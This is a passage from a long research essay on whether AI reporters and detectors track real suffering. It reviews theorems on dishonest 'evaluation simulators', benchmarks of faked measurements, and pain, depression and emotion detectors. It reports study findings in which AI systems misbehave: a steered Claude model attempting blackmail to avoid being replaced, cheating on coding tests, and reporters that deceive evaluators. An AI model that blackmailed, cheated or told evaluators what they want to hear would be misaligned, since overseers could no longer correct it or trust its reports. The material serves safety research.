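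A robot that observes only crying can't be certain whether a patient is suffering, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The theorem also doesn't apply to pain that leaves no trace in the record. But rewarding true answers encourages honesty even when the evidence is incomplete. A referee who earns a bonus for every call that a perfect video check confirms should always make the call that seems most likely to be right. Training a robot on perfectly accurate labels would give it the same incentive.

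### Predictable mistakes in the labels

The evaluator is the person or machine that checks the agent's answers. The agent earns 1 point when its answer matches the evaluator's best guess and 0 otherwise. Friedl and colleagues call the evaluator's mistakes learnable if, in some training situation, the agent's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. Under Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. It becomes an evaluation simulator, their more general term for a human simulator.

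Suppose some patients look calm but have a racing pulse and have not slept, and the robot has worked out that 90% of them are suffering. Nurses who see only their faces label 80% of them "not suffering", and the robot earns a point when its answer matches the nurses' label. If it answers "suffering", it will be right 90% of the time but earn the point only 20% of the time, so the best policy in training is to answer "not suffering".

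Random mistakes do not have this effect. If the nurses were just careless and mislabelled one patient in five regardless of condition, the answer "suffering" would match their label with probability

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

The honest answer would still earn the most unless the nurses were wrong at least half the time, since there are only two possible answers and their mistakes are random.

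Labels of suffering are likely to contain the harmful kind of mistake, because the same kinds of situations tend to mislead observers. Someone who judges by appearance will tend to underestimate the suffering of patients who suppress their expressions or have had a muscle relaxant. Asking patients wouldn't necessarily help, because if those who are eager to go home tend to understate their pain, a robot can learn that pattern too.

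Even when an observer's mistakes are regular, the robot can learn them only if it can identify cases where the observer is probably wrong. An observer who labelled every motionless patient in the isolated forearm studies as unresponsive would be wrong about roughly a third of them, always in the same direction. But if the robot knew nothing else about these patients, its best guess for each would also be "unresponsive", matching the label. The mistakes become learnable once the robot can pick out a group in which most patients would respond, perhaps from the dose they received. The more the robot knows, the more of the observer's mistakes it can learn, yet the designers want to elicit its knowledge precisely because it knows more than the observer does.

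The theorem covers only agents that earn the highest possible reward in training. A reporter that fits the labels slightly less well might ignore some of the mistakes in them. In an experiment by Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, strong language models learned from a weaker model's labels and avoided some, but not all, of its errors. Christiano and colleagues expect that a training method that favoured the direct translator when the labels were perfect would still favour it if a small enough share of them were wrong. They suggest that if 10,000 examples were enough to train the reporter, the method could tolerate any error rate well below 1 in 10,000.

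They also propose ways to reach such low rates. Designers could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that it is wrong, and an AI critic could point out reasons for doubt. For a calm patient with a racing pulse, the critic might mention the pulse, and the nurse would then leave the recording unlabelled. Designers could also look for the few examples that most affect how the reporter answers in confusing cases, and recheck or discard them. These precautions would help most with mistakes that the nurse can recognise after a hint, and would do little about mistakes that come from a shared false belief, such as all doctors and nurses wrongly thinking that a certain drug relieves pain.

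### Perfect labels in training

Even if the precautions succeed and every remaining label is correct, training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. Theorem 5.2 shows that this can happen when evaluators make no mistakes in training but would make some in other circumstances, and the training method is indifferent between robustly capable agents.

An agent might learn to say what is true or to say what its evaluator believes. If the evaluator is always right during training, both goals lead to the same answers, so nothing in the training data favours honesty. The answers can differ once the evaluator can be wrong. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an AI that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's correct labels. When it later meets code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice, it might report the flaws or predict that the engineer would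 approve. The same could happen with a robot trained only on patients whom any nurse can judge correctly.

Friedl and colleagues call this an impossibility theorem because it rules out certainty. They do not show that training is likely to produce an evaluation simulator, or estimate how often it would. The conclusion follows fairly directly from the assumption that training does not distinguish between agents that do equally well. That assumption is reasonable for a method that uses only an agent's answers, since these agents give the same answers. But real training methods have biases, for example towards simpler rules, and these might favour honesty or work against it. The theorem does not rule out methods that favour the direct translator by examining how a reporter works, which Christiano and colleagues were already looking for, or methods that use the network's internal activations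 as feedback.

Theorems 4.1 and 5.1 also assume that the agent's answer doesn't affect anything else that its reward depends on. The assumption holds if a reporter only answers questions about old recordings. It may fail if the answers determine how the robot treats its patients, because the treatment changes what the evaluator sees next.

More seriously for this purpose, Friedl and colleagues assume that the designers and the agent share the same variables and understand each question the same way. They acknowledge that this sets aside any mismatch between the two ontologies, and ask what an honest answer would be if a question referred to nothing in the agent's model. A reporter could meet their definition of honesty while linking "suffering" to the wrong part of the robot's world model.

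### Experiments on tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) tests whether language models can learn to recognise good-looking results that are not real. It uses four sets of examples, each with several yes-or-no measurements and a true answer that the methods under test could not use in training. The measurements always match the truth in a trusted part of each set, but an untrusted part includes "fake positives", which look good on every measurement although the truth is bad. If the measurements on a hospital ward were face, voice and pulse, a fake positive would be a patient in pain whom the robot has made to look comfortable on all three.

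One set consists of short computer programs about a diamond in a vault. A "protector" and a "robber" each take a few actions, and the program then prints the vault's greatest shine, its greatest hardness and a description of its contents. In one fake positive, the protector rewrites the functions that report the shine and the contents, and the robber then replaces the diamond with a rock that is just as hard. All three measurements still indicate a diamond. The training data contained 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 10% were fake positives and 40% were real positives.

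In another set, GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI that has to make a certain profit by a deadline. In some of them, the AI plans to forge the bank's website instead. GPT-4 also predicted what an auditor would learn from the website, a call to the bank and the transaction records, and these predictions served as the measurements. It then supplied the "true" answer about whether the account really held the money. Of the 3,825 training stories, 11% were trusted. The other two sets concerned edited texts and computer functions that might pass their tests without being correct.

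Roger and colleagues first trained a model to predict the measurements, then tried several ways of using it to separate real positives from fake ones. One was to train a probe on the model's internal activations to recognise examples whose measurements disagree. A failed attempt at tampering often fools one sensor but not the others, and they hoped the probe would also respond to successful attempts. On the ward, such a probe might learn from patients with calm faces and racing pulses, and then detect patients whose pulse the robot had learned to lower as well.

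Roger and colleagues scored each method by how often it would rank a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing would score 50%. As a ceiling, they used a classifier trained on the true answers. On the diamond programs, four methods beat the simple baselines. The paper describes these methods as close to the ceiling in one place and well short of it in another. On the stories, the probe for disagreement did best but was far from perfect, while the ceiling was almost perfect. The probe also beat the baselines on the edited texts. On the computer functions, no method did much better than the baselines.

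The stories also illustrate the risk in Theorem 5.2. Roger and colleagues trained probes only on trusted stories, where every label was right, but the rule the probes learned failed on the untrusted stories. The probes scored well below 50% there, ranking fake successes above real ones more often than not.

These results are early and somewhat artificial. Researchers wrote the tampering into the data by hand or had GPT-4 generate it, so no AI had learned to tamper in pursuit of a reward. They also used the true answers to decide which methods to feature in the main paper, which designers who lack those answers could not do. The models were small, with at most 7 billion parameters.

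In a post about the paper, *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, the researchers argued that tampering may be considerably easier to detect than other things an AI knows. Later that year, in *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, they compared detecting tampering with the problem Burns and colleagues studied, in which a strong model learns from a weaker one's labels. They thought detecting tampering was more likely to work than solving that problem in general, but less valuable. Friedl and colleagues cite the benchmarks as a model for testing future solutions to ELK.

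Theorem 5.2 applies only partly to the probe for disagreement, because the probe uses the model's internal activations and a clue about tampering as well as the model's answers. This extra information gives some basis for choosing between rules that both fit the trusted examples, but the results show that it doesn't guarantee the right choice. The method also needs a trusted set in which the measurements match the truth, which is hard to obtain for suffering. A stoic patient may suffer with a calm face, a quiet voice and a steady pulse, without any interference from the robot. If designers put this patient in the trusted set, they would teach the probe that such signs mean comfort. Their labels would again contain mistakes, which the robot might learn to predict.

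### Telling the model who is judging

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) proposes labelling each training example with a description of the evaluator, including the evaluator's flaws. In use, the model receives a description of a better evaluator than any described in training. For the care robot, the training descriptions might be "a nurse who saw only the video" and "a nurse who also had the drug chart". The designers would then ask for the answer that someone who knows exactly how the patient feels would give.

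In their first experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write about politics using only biased articles, in four styles from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. One version of the model was trained with the correct description of each article, another with randomly shuffled descriptions, and a third with none. They then tested all three on 1,350 new pairs of requests, with each pair asking for opposite sides of the same issue. The version trained with correct descriptions scored 64.8% for even-handedness when told that its evaluator was unbiased. The version with shuffled descriptions scored 49.4%, and the version with none scored 49.8%.

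The model scored 82.0% before any of this training. Training on the biased articles lowered its score by 32 percentage points without descriptions, and by about half as much with accurate descriptions. The grader was a language model from the same family as the one that wrote the articles, so Harris and colleagues treat the scores as a rough guide.

Their second experiment is closer to ELK, because the model had to choose between the truth and what would please a user. Another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, saw a one-digit addition problem with a user's answer and had to judge whether it was correct. The model earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and *s* points for approving one, where *s* measured how much the evaluator liked agreement. In training, *s* ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and one version of the model received a description of the evaluator that matched the value of *s*. In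 the test, the description indicated an evaluator with no bias toward agreement.

The average rate of false approvals was 21.6% with correct descriptions, 47.6% with shuffled descriptions and 47.9% with none. Average accuracy was 73.8% with correct descriptions, 48.4% with shuffled ones and 51.5% with none. Six of the nine training runs with correct descriptions learned to respond strongly to them, but the other three kept the original model's tendency to agree with users.

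The test was also easier than the one a care robot would face. Whenever *s* was below 1, the model earned more by rejecting a wrong answer than by approving it. Part of the training therefore rewarded the truth, and the model could tell from the descriptions which part. If all values of *s* were equally common, a model without descriptions would have earned an average of 1 point for approving a wrong answer, the same as for rejecting one. It had almost no incentive to improve. If nurses consistently misjudged muted patients, the robot would get no examples in which reporting the truth about those patients earned more.

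The method still has the problem behind the theorems, because the model gets the most reward in training by matching the evaluator and so learns to simulate evaluators. Harris and colleagues hope that simulating a perfect evaluator will amount to telling the truth, but no training example shows what a perfect evaluator would say. A model that responds to a request for the perfect evaluator's answer with the best real evaluator's answer, mistakes included, could score just as well in training as one that reports its own beliefs. The Alignment Research Center had raised a similar objection to prize entries that trained a reporter on a series of increasingly careful human judges. Even if each label came with the judge's place in the series, the reporter might behave badly when asked about a judge better than any in the data.

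The model's response to the new description therefore depends largely on how it already interprets the words. That interpretation may be good enough for arithmetic, since a language model has been trained on many correct sums and can work out what a strict grader would accept. It would also have been trained on a great deal of writing about suffering, but much of that comes from people who judged others' suffering by how they looked and sounded.

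## What pain, depression and emotion detectors measure

Researchers have built estimators of pain, depression and emotion that use brain scans, faces, voices, interviews or the internal activity of language models. Many are accurate in ordinary cases, where the state and its correlates occur together.

Three tests can help show whether a detector tracks a state or its correlates. A separation test looks at people in whom the two don't match, such as a stoic patient who shows little of the pain they feel or a person with a broken leg who feels no pain, and checks which one the reading follows. A look-alike test uses conditions that resemble the state. For instance, a pain detector should give a low reading for someone who is merely startled or waiting for an injection. An intervention test changes one thing and checks the effect. A painkiller should lower a pain reading, but a muscle relaxant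 should not. In a computer model, researchers can also change the variable behind the reading and see whether behaviour changes as it would if the state had changed.

Each test needs some cases in which people have good grounds for knowing the subject's state. Usually they ask the subject, but a rare genetic condition can also provide those grounds.

### A brain signature of physical pain

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. Pain reliably activates several brain regions, including the thalamus, the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex. Researchers call these regions the pain matrix, but their activity does badly on the look-alike test. *Common brain activations for painful and non-painful aversive stimuli* describes a 2011 experiment in which painful stimuli and unpleasant but painless ones activated similar regions.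 The strength of the response largely followed how much a stimulus stood out, whether or not it hurt. According to *From the Pain Matrix to Functional Networks*, the response also depends on novelty, expectation and attention.

In 2013, the neuroscientist Tor Wager and colleagues looked for a pattern of activity across many brain regions that predicts how much pain a person feels, rather than asking which regions were active. They called this pattern the neurologic pain signature. Each small volume of the brain gets a weight, and the score is the weighted sum of the activity, so two scans with the same total activity can have different scores. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* reports that the study had 114 participants.

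*Distinct Brain Systems Mediate the Effects of Nociceptive Input and Self-Regulation* sums up four studies of the pain signature. In 90–100% of participants, the signature distinguished bodily pain from painless warmth, from waiting for pain, from remembering it, and from looking at distressing images related to social rejection. This is a strong result on the look-alike test. The signature also passed an intervention test, since the opioid painkiller remifentanil substantially reduced the response. The response was also stronger when participants felt more pain from a stimulus of the same strength, so the signature doesn't just measure the stimulus.

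A signature that separates bodily pain from the hurt of rejection measures pain better, but may therefore overlook other kinds of suffering. A care robot that relied on it would probably miss the fear of a patient who lies awake worrying that a tumour will come back.

Later work found that the signature can differ from reported pain even when the pain is bodily. A placebo is an inert treatment that can reduce the pain people report because they expect it to help. Zunhammer, Bingel and Wager (2018) found that placebos have only very small effects on the signature. They concluded that placebos act on pain largely through brain mechanisms other than the processing of danger signals from the body. If so, the signature misses some real relief. A sceptic could reply that placebos mainly change what people report, in which case the signature should change little. We can't tell which view is right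 from the scans alone, because the only other evidence of relief is the report. The effects of drugs that act on the body are easier to interpret. An anti-inflammatory drug did affect the signature in patients with arthritis of the knee, as the title of *The neurologic pain signature responds to nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory treatment vs placebo* indicates.

### Brain responses without pain, and pain without the regions

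In *The “pain matrix” in pain-free individuals*, Salomons, Iannetti and colleagues (2016) ran a separation test by scanning two people born unable to feel pain and four people of similar age who could. The two pain-free people had a mutation that disabled a channel that nerves outside the brain and spinal cord need to signal pain, but their sense of touch was intact.

Each participant received 24 one-second presses on the back of the right hand from a tip 0.2 mm wide. The two groups found the presses about equally intense, averaging 4.6 out of 10 for the pain-free people and 4.4 for the others. The others rated their pain 3.2 out of 10 on average, while the pain-free people felt none. Yet both pain-free people had normal activity in the pain matrix. Salomons and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups across the whole matrix or in the four regions they checked separately.

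Comparing two people with four could reveal only a very large difference, so it does not show that the responses were identical. But the main finding does not depend on that comparison. Two people who felt no pain had the brain activity that a review from the previous year had described as most likely to mean pain.

Scientific American's *The Battle over Pain in the Brain* reports Wager's objection that Salomons and colleagues had not isolated pain-related activity in the comparison group. He would have measured how that group's activity changed as the stimulus grew stronger, then looked for the same change in the pain-free people. He thinks that patterns within the pain matrix can be specific to pain even if its regions are not. The study measured activity by region and did not calculate Wager's signature, so it is evidence against inferring pain from which regions are active, but it does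 not test the signature in people who can't feel pain.

*Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* describes the opposite case, a patient with extensive damage to the insula, anterior cingulate and amygdala on both sides of the brain. Judging by reports, facial expression, cries, withdrawal from the stimulus and bodily responses such as heart rate, the patient still felt pain, sometimes excessively. Activity in these regions is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for pain, and a detector that relied on it could register pain that is absent or miss pain that is present.

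*A distributed brain response predicting the facial expression of acute nociceptive pain* found that existing brain signatures of pain could not predict healthy volunteers' facial expressions during painful heat. A new signature trained to predict those expressions had little or no overlap with the existing ones. A robot with a brain scanner and a robot with a camera might therefore estimate different levels of pain in the same patient, even if both estimators worked as intended.

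### A pain detector trained on observers' scores

Cameras are much more practical than scanners at a bedside. In *Automatic pain assessment from facial action units in ICU patients*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2026) made 251 one-minute recordings of 61 patients in intensive care after surgery. They used software to measure 17 facial movements, such as lowering the brow or tightening the eyelids, and trained several kinds of model to tell recordings of patients in pain from the rest. They picked out six movements that worked better than those in a standard pain index, which adds up the strength of a fixed set of facial movements. To show the index's weakness, they describe two patients whose movements looked alike, although one was young and in severe pain and the other was elderly and in mild pain.

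The labels came from a nurse and a doctor, who scored each patient's facial expression, body movements, muscle tension and vocal sounds from 0 to 2 each. A total of 3 or more out of 8 counted as severe pain. The detector therefore used the face to predict a score based partly on the face. The nurse and the doctor agreed closely, but this shows only that they interpreted the same signs the same way. Of the four variables in the earlier table of unusual patients, the observer's conclusion is the one this detector comes closest to measuring.

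Testing whether the detector measures pain or its expression would need patients whose faces do not reflect their pain. Cui and colleagues excluded anyone who was paralysed, deeply sedated, under a muscle relaxant, or unable or unwilling to report pain. The exclusions were sensible for a first study of facial movements, but they removed the patients most likely to show which it measures. All the remaining patients could communicate pain in words or gestures, so a good next step would be to compare the detector's output with their own ratings.

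### Depression classifiers that used the interviewer's questions

A detector's output can even depend on someone other than the patient. In *DAIC-WOZ*, Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024) examined interviews that many researchers use to train depression classifiers. A person in another room controls the animated interviewer, Ellie, who has 191 fixed prompts ranging from "uh huh" to questions about sleep. Participants also fill in a symptom questionnaire, and their scores determine who counts as depressed.

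Burdisso and colleagues trained two types of model on 107 interviews and evaluated them on another 35. They trained one version of each type on the participants' words and another on Ellie's prompts alone. They compared the versions by F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and combines how many members of a group a model finds with how often it is right when it assigns someone to that group. The first type, a transformer, scored 0.72 with the participants' words and 0.84 with Ellie's prompts. The second, a network that links interviews through the words they share, scored 0.85 and 0.88. The researchers then deliberately exploited the prompts by combining both versions of the second model, which scored 0.90, the best result from text alone on these interviews at the time.

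The prompts are informative because Ellie's later questions depend on earlier answers. Someone who mentions a diagnosis of depression gets further questions, such as whether they still go to therapy. These questions mostly come in the second half of the interview. The transformer still scored 0.84 when given only Ellie's prompts from that half, but 0.60 when given only those from the first half. In one interview, the other model based its classification on just four of Ellie's questions. They did not include whether the participant had ever been diagnosed with depression, presumably because people who are not depressed get that question too.

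These classifiers respond to a history of treatment, which correlates with depression. They could easily miss a depressed person who has never sought help, or flag someone who has recovered but still sees a therapist. They would also fail an intervention test, because the classification could change if Ellie stopped asking about therapy, even if the participant's mood stayed the same.

Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, looked for the same effect in two more collections. In Italian interviews, where the interviewer says very little, a transformer scored 0.98 with the interviewer's words and 0.79 with the participants'. Results were more mixed on test interviews that had played no part in choosing the models. For the original Ellie interviews, the transformer scored 0.53 with the prompts and 0.68 with the participants' words. In a larger collection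 with a fully automatic Ellie, it scored 0.56 with the prompts and 0.40 with the participants' words. The shortcut is therefore real, but the interviewer's words don't always produce better scores than the participants', and the scores of 0.84 and above were probably somewhat too high.

### Depression detectors on new patients

Testing a detector at another hospital is a rough separation test, because features that correlated with depression at the first hospital may not at the second. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that the detector ranks a random depressed person above a random healthy one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

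Menne, Dörr and colleagues had earlier reached an AUC of 0.93 in detecting depression from voice recordings of 96 people in Aachen, Germany. In *Validating objective and scalable speech markers of depression* (2026), they trained a model on the Aachen recordings and tested it on 39 people in Oldenburg, who did the same storytelling tasks in the same language. The AUC fell to 0.63. The model flagged 19 of the 20 depressed patients, but also 13 of the 19 healthy people.

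A model that used only age, sex and years of education did about as well, with an AUC of 0.67. After the researchers removed the effects of age and education from the voice measurements, the AUC was 0.59, which could be due to chance in such a small group. A questionnaire that asked people about their symptoms reached 0.82.

Shimmer is the variation in loudness from one vibration of the vocal folds to the next, and it makes a voice sound hoarse. When telling a sad story, depressed patients had an average shimmer of 14.7% at both the Aachen and Oldenburg hospitals. Healthy people averaged 12.7% in Aachen and 16.9% in Oldenburg. High shimmer would therefore have suggested depression in Aachen but health in Oldenburg. The hospitals had recorded on different tablets, and Menne and colleagues attributed the reversal to recording conditions.

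Combining data from many hospitals may not help, because a model can learn to recognise the hospital. Suppose two hospitals each supply recordings of 100 people, of whom 50 are depressed at the first hospital and 10 at the second. A detector that gives everyone from the first hospital the higher of two scores will have an AUC of 0.74 without using any signs of depression in the recordings.

Polak, Dudek and Hemmerling (2026), in *A corpus-only AUC diagnostic for pooled speech-based depression detection*, calculated how well depression could be predicted from knowing only which collection a recording came from. Across five real collections, with 590 speakers in three languages, this gave an AUC of 0.70, because the proportion of depressed speakers ranged from 11% to 52%. Simple models could identify the collection from the sound at least 97.5% of the time. When all five collections were mixed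 for training and testing, depression detectors had AUCs between 0.63 and 0.73, depending on how the sound was represented. When each detector was tested on a collection left out of its training, the average AUCs were between 0.43 and 0.48, slightly worse than guessing.

To check the explanation, Polak and colleagues removed speakers until 19% of the remaining speakers in each collection were depressed. This cut the gap between the two kinds of evaluation from 0.21 to 0.02 for one way of representing the sound. Removing a similar number of speakers while keeping the original proportions did not change the gap. The two evaluations also weighted the training examples differently, so the gap does not measure the shortcut exactly.

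Detectors that use faces may transfer a little better. *Do Depressive Facial Patterns Transfer Across Cultures and Contexts?* (Sadeghi, Richer and colleagues, 2026) combined a German trial of 256 people, half of them with a depressive disorder, with 275 English interviews from the larger Ellie collection. The best AUC for identifying depressed people across the two datasets was 0.70. Predictions of depression severity transferred less well.

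In the German trial, some participants practised "anti-depressive" facial expressions with live feedback on a screen. Sadeghi and colleagues write that depression severity was easiest to predict while participants passively watched the screen, because deliberate changes of expression mask the subtle slowing of movement in depression. But they report in their abstract that the active exercises produced the stronger signals in the German data, so the comparison is less clear than their explanation suggests. If the explanation is right, a care robot could lower a facial estimate of depression by coaching patients to smile.

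Arias de la Torre, Dahl and colleagues (2026) give a more favourable assessment in *Use and Performance of Language-based Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models*, a review of ten studies with 3,001 participants. They conclude that these models, especially those that analyse text, perform about as well as standard screening questionnaires. But most of the studies tested their models only on data from the source they had trained on, and half used the Ellie interviews or the larger collection. Nine of the ten also judged the models by their agreement with a symptom questionnaire, so even a perfect score would mean only that a model had predicted what people report about themselves. That may be good enough for screening, since a doctor can follow up. *Facial Expressions as a Nexus for Health Assessment* reports that most studies of facial pain detection also rely on a single dataset.

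### Emotion vectors in a language model

Language models offer a different kind of reading, because researchers can inspect and change their internal activity directly. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each token, each layer of the model produces a long list of numbers called activations. An emotion vector is a direction in the space of these lists, and the reading is how far the activations point in that direction.

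To find the vectors, the researchers chose 171 words for emotions, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, they had the model write 1,200 stories about a character who feels that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. They averaged the activations over each story from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and then over all the stories for that emotion. They then subtracted the average for all the emotions from each emotion's average, which removes whatever the stories have in common.

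The readings still sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion, so the researchers ran the model on emotionally neutral conversations, found the directions that accounted for half of the variation in its activations, and removed them from every emotion vector. If neutral conversations differ mainly in how formal they are, for instance, this stops formality from affecting the readings. The main results were similar without this step, and the researchers expect that some confounds remain. The step may not remove a correlate that seldom appears in neutral text. Danger, for example, accompanies fear in many stories but should rarely come up in a neutral conversation.

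### The painkiller test and steering

The researchers then checked whether the vectors respond to meaning or merely to emotional words. They wrote a message in which a user mentions taking Tylenol (paracetamol) for back pain, and varied only the dose, from safe to dangerous. The readings changed with the dose.

In another version, the user feels great, has no pain left and wants help getting more Tylenol. The dose is either 1,000 mg or a life-threatening 8,000 mg. With the larger dose, the reading for "terrified" was higher in the model's later layers, even on the user's words. The difference was greatest just before the model's reply. Sofroniew and colleagues think this reflects the model's assessment of the situation rather than of the feeling the user expresses.

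This tests whether the "terrified" reading follows danger or felt distress, because the user is in danger but cheerful. The reading follows the danger. That is useful in an assistant that ought to warn the user, but a designer would be wrong to treat the reading as a measure of the user's present distress.

The researchers also used the vectors to steer the model, adding a small multiple of a vector to its activations, or subtracting it, while the model was working. In one experiment, the model repeatedly chose between pairs of activities. Steering with "blissful" made it favour the steered activities more, and "hostile" made it favour them less. Across 35 emotions, the effects of steering closely matched the correlations between the readings and the model's original preferences.

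Steering also affected how the model behaved under pressure. In one fictional scenario, the model works as a company's email assistant and learns that another AI is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate to 72%, while subtracting it or adding the "calm" vector lowered the rate to 0%. The researchers used an early version because the final one too often recognised the scenario as a test.

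In another experiment, the model had to write code that passed tests no legitimate solution could satisfy. As the researchers went from subtracting the "desperate" vector to adding it, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70%. In one example, the steered model cheated but its writing contained no clear sign of desperation, so an evaluator who read only the text would have missed the steering.

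These interventions show that the vectors affect the model's behaviour, which correlations alone could not establish. They do not show that the model feels anything, and Sofroniew and colleagues take no position on that question. They also do not show that the vectors measure how a user feels, because steering tested their effect on the assistant's behaviour. The equivalent test for a patient would be to relieve the patient's distress and check whether the reading falls.

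### Which emotion the vectors follow

The most important finding for the care robot is that the vectors represent whichever emotion is relevant to the text the model is currently processing or about to write. They do not by themselves track how any one person feels over the course of a conversation.

Earlier context still affects the readings. The researchers compared two messages about a tenth wedding anniversary, one from a user whose marriage had been going well and one from a user whose marriage had been hard. Both continued with the same sentence about a big party. In the later layers, the "happy" reading stayed higher through that sentence when the marriage was going well. In other texts, two people felt different emotions. When the text mentioned the first person again, the reading for that person's emotion rose while the other stayed low. The model could evidently retrieve what it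 had inferred about someone when it became relevant, without representing it all the time.

Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a constant representation of a character's emotion. They generated dialogues in which a character had a stated emotion and either showed it, hid it or talked about something else. They trained a probe to identify which of 15 emotions the character had. On new dialogues of the same kinds, it was right between 39% and 83% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages with the highest readings had little recognisable emotion. The probe had probably learned quirks of the generated dialogues, much as the voice detectors had learned quirks of their recordings.

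This failure does not rule out a lasting representation. It might take a form that such a probe can't find, or the model might store the information at earlier points in the text and retrieve it when needed. The search also found a representation of "deflected" emotion, which responds when a character stays outwardly calm in a situation that would normally provoke anger, for example. That could be useful for assessing stoic patients, but the experiments did not involve any patients.

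In conversations, the model uses separate vectors for the current speaker's emotion and the other party's emotion. The researchers separated them by generating dialogues in which a person and an AI assistant had independently chosen emotions. The vector for the person's fear during the person's turn closely resembled the vector for the assistant's fear during the assistant's turn. Both were nearly unrelated to the vector for the other party's fear. The same division appeared when the speakers were just "Person 1" and "Person 2", so the vectors are not specific to the user or the assistant. The other-party vectors also seem to partly represent how the current speaker might react to that emotion.

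### What a reward on a "distress" vector would refer to

If the care robot ran on a language model, its designers could make a "distress" vector from stories about distressed characters and reward the robot for low readings. What the reward referred to would depend on which vector they used and where in the conversation they read it.

| Vector | Where the designers read it | What the reading would mainly refer to |
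|---|---|---|
| Current speaker's distress | The patient's words | Distress relevant to what the patient is saying at that moment |
| Current speaker's distress | The robot's words | Distress relevant to the robot's own reply, such as a worried tone |
| Other party's distress | The robot's words | Distress attributed to the patient, mixed with how the robot might react to it |

None of these is the patient's suffering over the past hour. A patient in severe pain might spend ten minutes talking happily about a grandchild, and the reading on those words could be low. It might rise when the patient described the wound, so the average would depend partly on what the patient talked about. The vectors also respond to fictional characters, so the reading could go up if the patient read aloud from a novel about a frightened child, even if the patient was enjoying the book.

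The vector in the third row comes closest to what the designers want, but it still represents distress that the model attributes to a speaker from a text. If the robot's record contains no information about a paralysed patient's pain, the vector cannot reflect that pain. If the record does contain clues, the model may be able to combine them into a good estimate of how the patient has been faring. But the designers would then have to extract that estimate by asking the model a question or training a reporter, and the reporter could again be a human simulator.

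## Training language models on estimated feelings

The simplest way to have a language model estimate someone's feelings is to ask it for a number. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, July 2025), from researchers at the Chinese technology company Tencent, uses such a number as the reward for training. The researchers trained a small language model to comfort upset characters. A second language model played each character and kept a running score of how the character felt.

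### From a reply to a reward

The simulated users come from an earlier Tencent system for testing chatbots, which Zhang, Ma and colleagues introduced in *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (2025). Before each conversation, the simulator receives a character to play, with a personality, a detailed account of something that has gone wrong, and an aim that it must not reveal. One character wants someone to listen, another wants practical advice, and another wants to hear that a quarrel was not their fault. The chatbot being trained sees only what the character writes.

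After each of the chatbot's replies, the simulator answers a fixed list of questions about what the chatbot meant, whether the reply suits the character's hidden aim, what the character would think, and how the character would feel about the reply. It then raises or lowers an emotion score, which runs from 0 to 100, by at most 10 points and writes the character's next message to match. The conversation ends when the score reaches 0 or 100, or when the turns run out. The reward is the final score divided by 100.

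Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 of these scenarios. They tested it on 100 new ones, which make up the Sentient Benchmark, and on everyday chat with characters who were not looking for support. The best version wrote private notes before each reply.

| Test | Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentient Benchmark | Average final score | 13.3 | 79.2 |
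| Sentient Benchmark | Conversations ending below 10 | 76% | 9% |
| Everyday chat | Average final score | 37.8 | 62.1 |
| Everyday chat | Conversations ending below 10 | 58% | 30% |

On the benchmark, the trained model came close to Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 82.4. The improvement carried over only partly to everyday chat, where the average score rose by 24 points, compared with 66 on the benchmark, and three in ten conversations still failed.

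### What the emotion score measures

By default, the language model DeepSeek-V3 played the characters in both training and testing. If the chatbot had learned a phrase that raised DeepSeek-V3's scores for no good reason, that phrase would have raised its test score too. Zhang and colleagues had found that four simulators ranked ten chatbots similarly, with correlations of at least 0.84, but those chatbots had not been trained on any of the four simulators' scores. The agreement therefore does not show that a chatbot trained on one simulator's scores would do as well with another.

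RLVER stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards. In mathematics, a verifiable reward usually comes from comparing an answer with a known solution. Wang and colleagues instead call a score verifiable because it results from a fixed series of reasoning steps that anyone can read afterwards, although nobody compares it with a real person's feelings.

The score correlates at 0.82 with the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire psychologists use to assess how well a counsellor relates to a client. This is cited as evidence that the score is psychologically sound, but DeepSeek-V3 filled in the questionnaire, based on thoughts the simulator had written for its characters. The correlation therefore shows that two language model outputs agree.

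Zhang and colleagues also asked four people to read 100 excerpts and decide whether each character's emotion should rise or fall. The simulator's answers matched theirs 85.3% of the time on average, more often than their answers matched each other's (78.5%). This is better evidence, but it concerns what an onlooker would conclude about a fictional character, which is the same kind of judgement a nurse makes when watching a stoic patient.

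The simulator's instructions define "emotion" as how much the character enjoys and is engaged in the conversation. The estimated quantity *Z* is therefore closer here to enjoyment of a conversation than to relief from suffering. Under this definition, the patient who talks happily about a grandchild would rightly get a high score, however bad the rest of the day was.

### Varied characters with the same simulator behind them

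Wang and colleagues argue that their method limits gaming. If every simulated user had the same preferences, a chatbot could learn one trick that works on all of them, so they gave the users many personalities and eight hidden aims. They also checked whether the chatbot earned points just by writing more, and found that the best version at first wrote shorter replies than the version without private notes.

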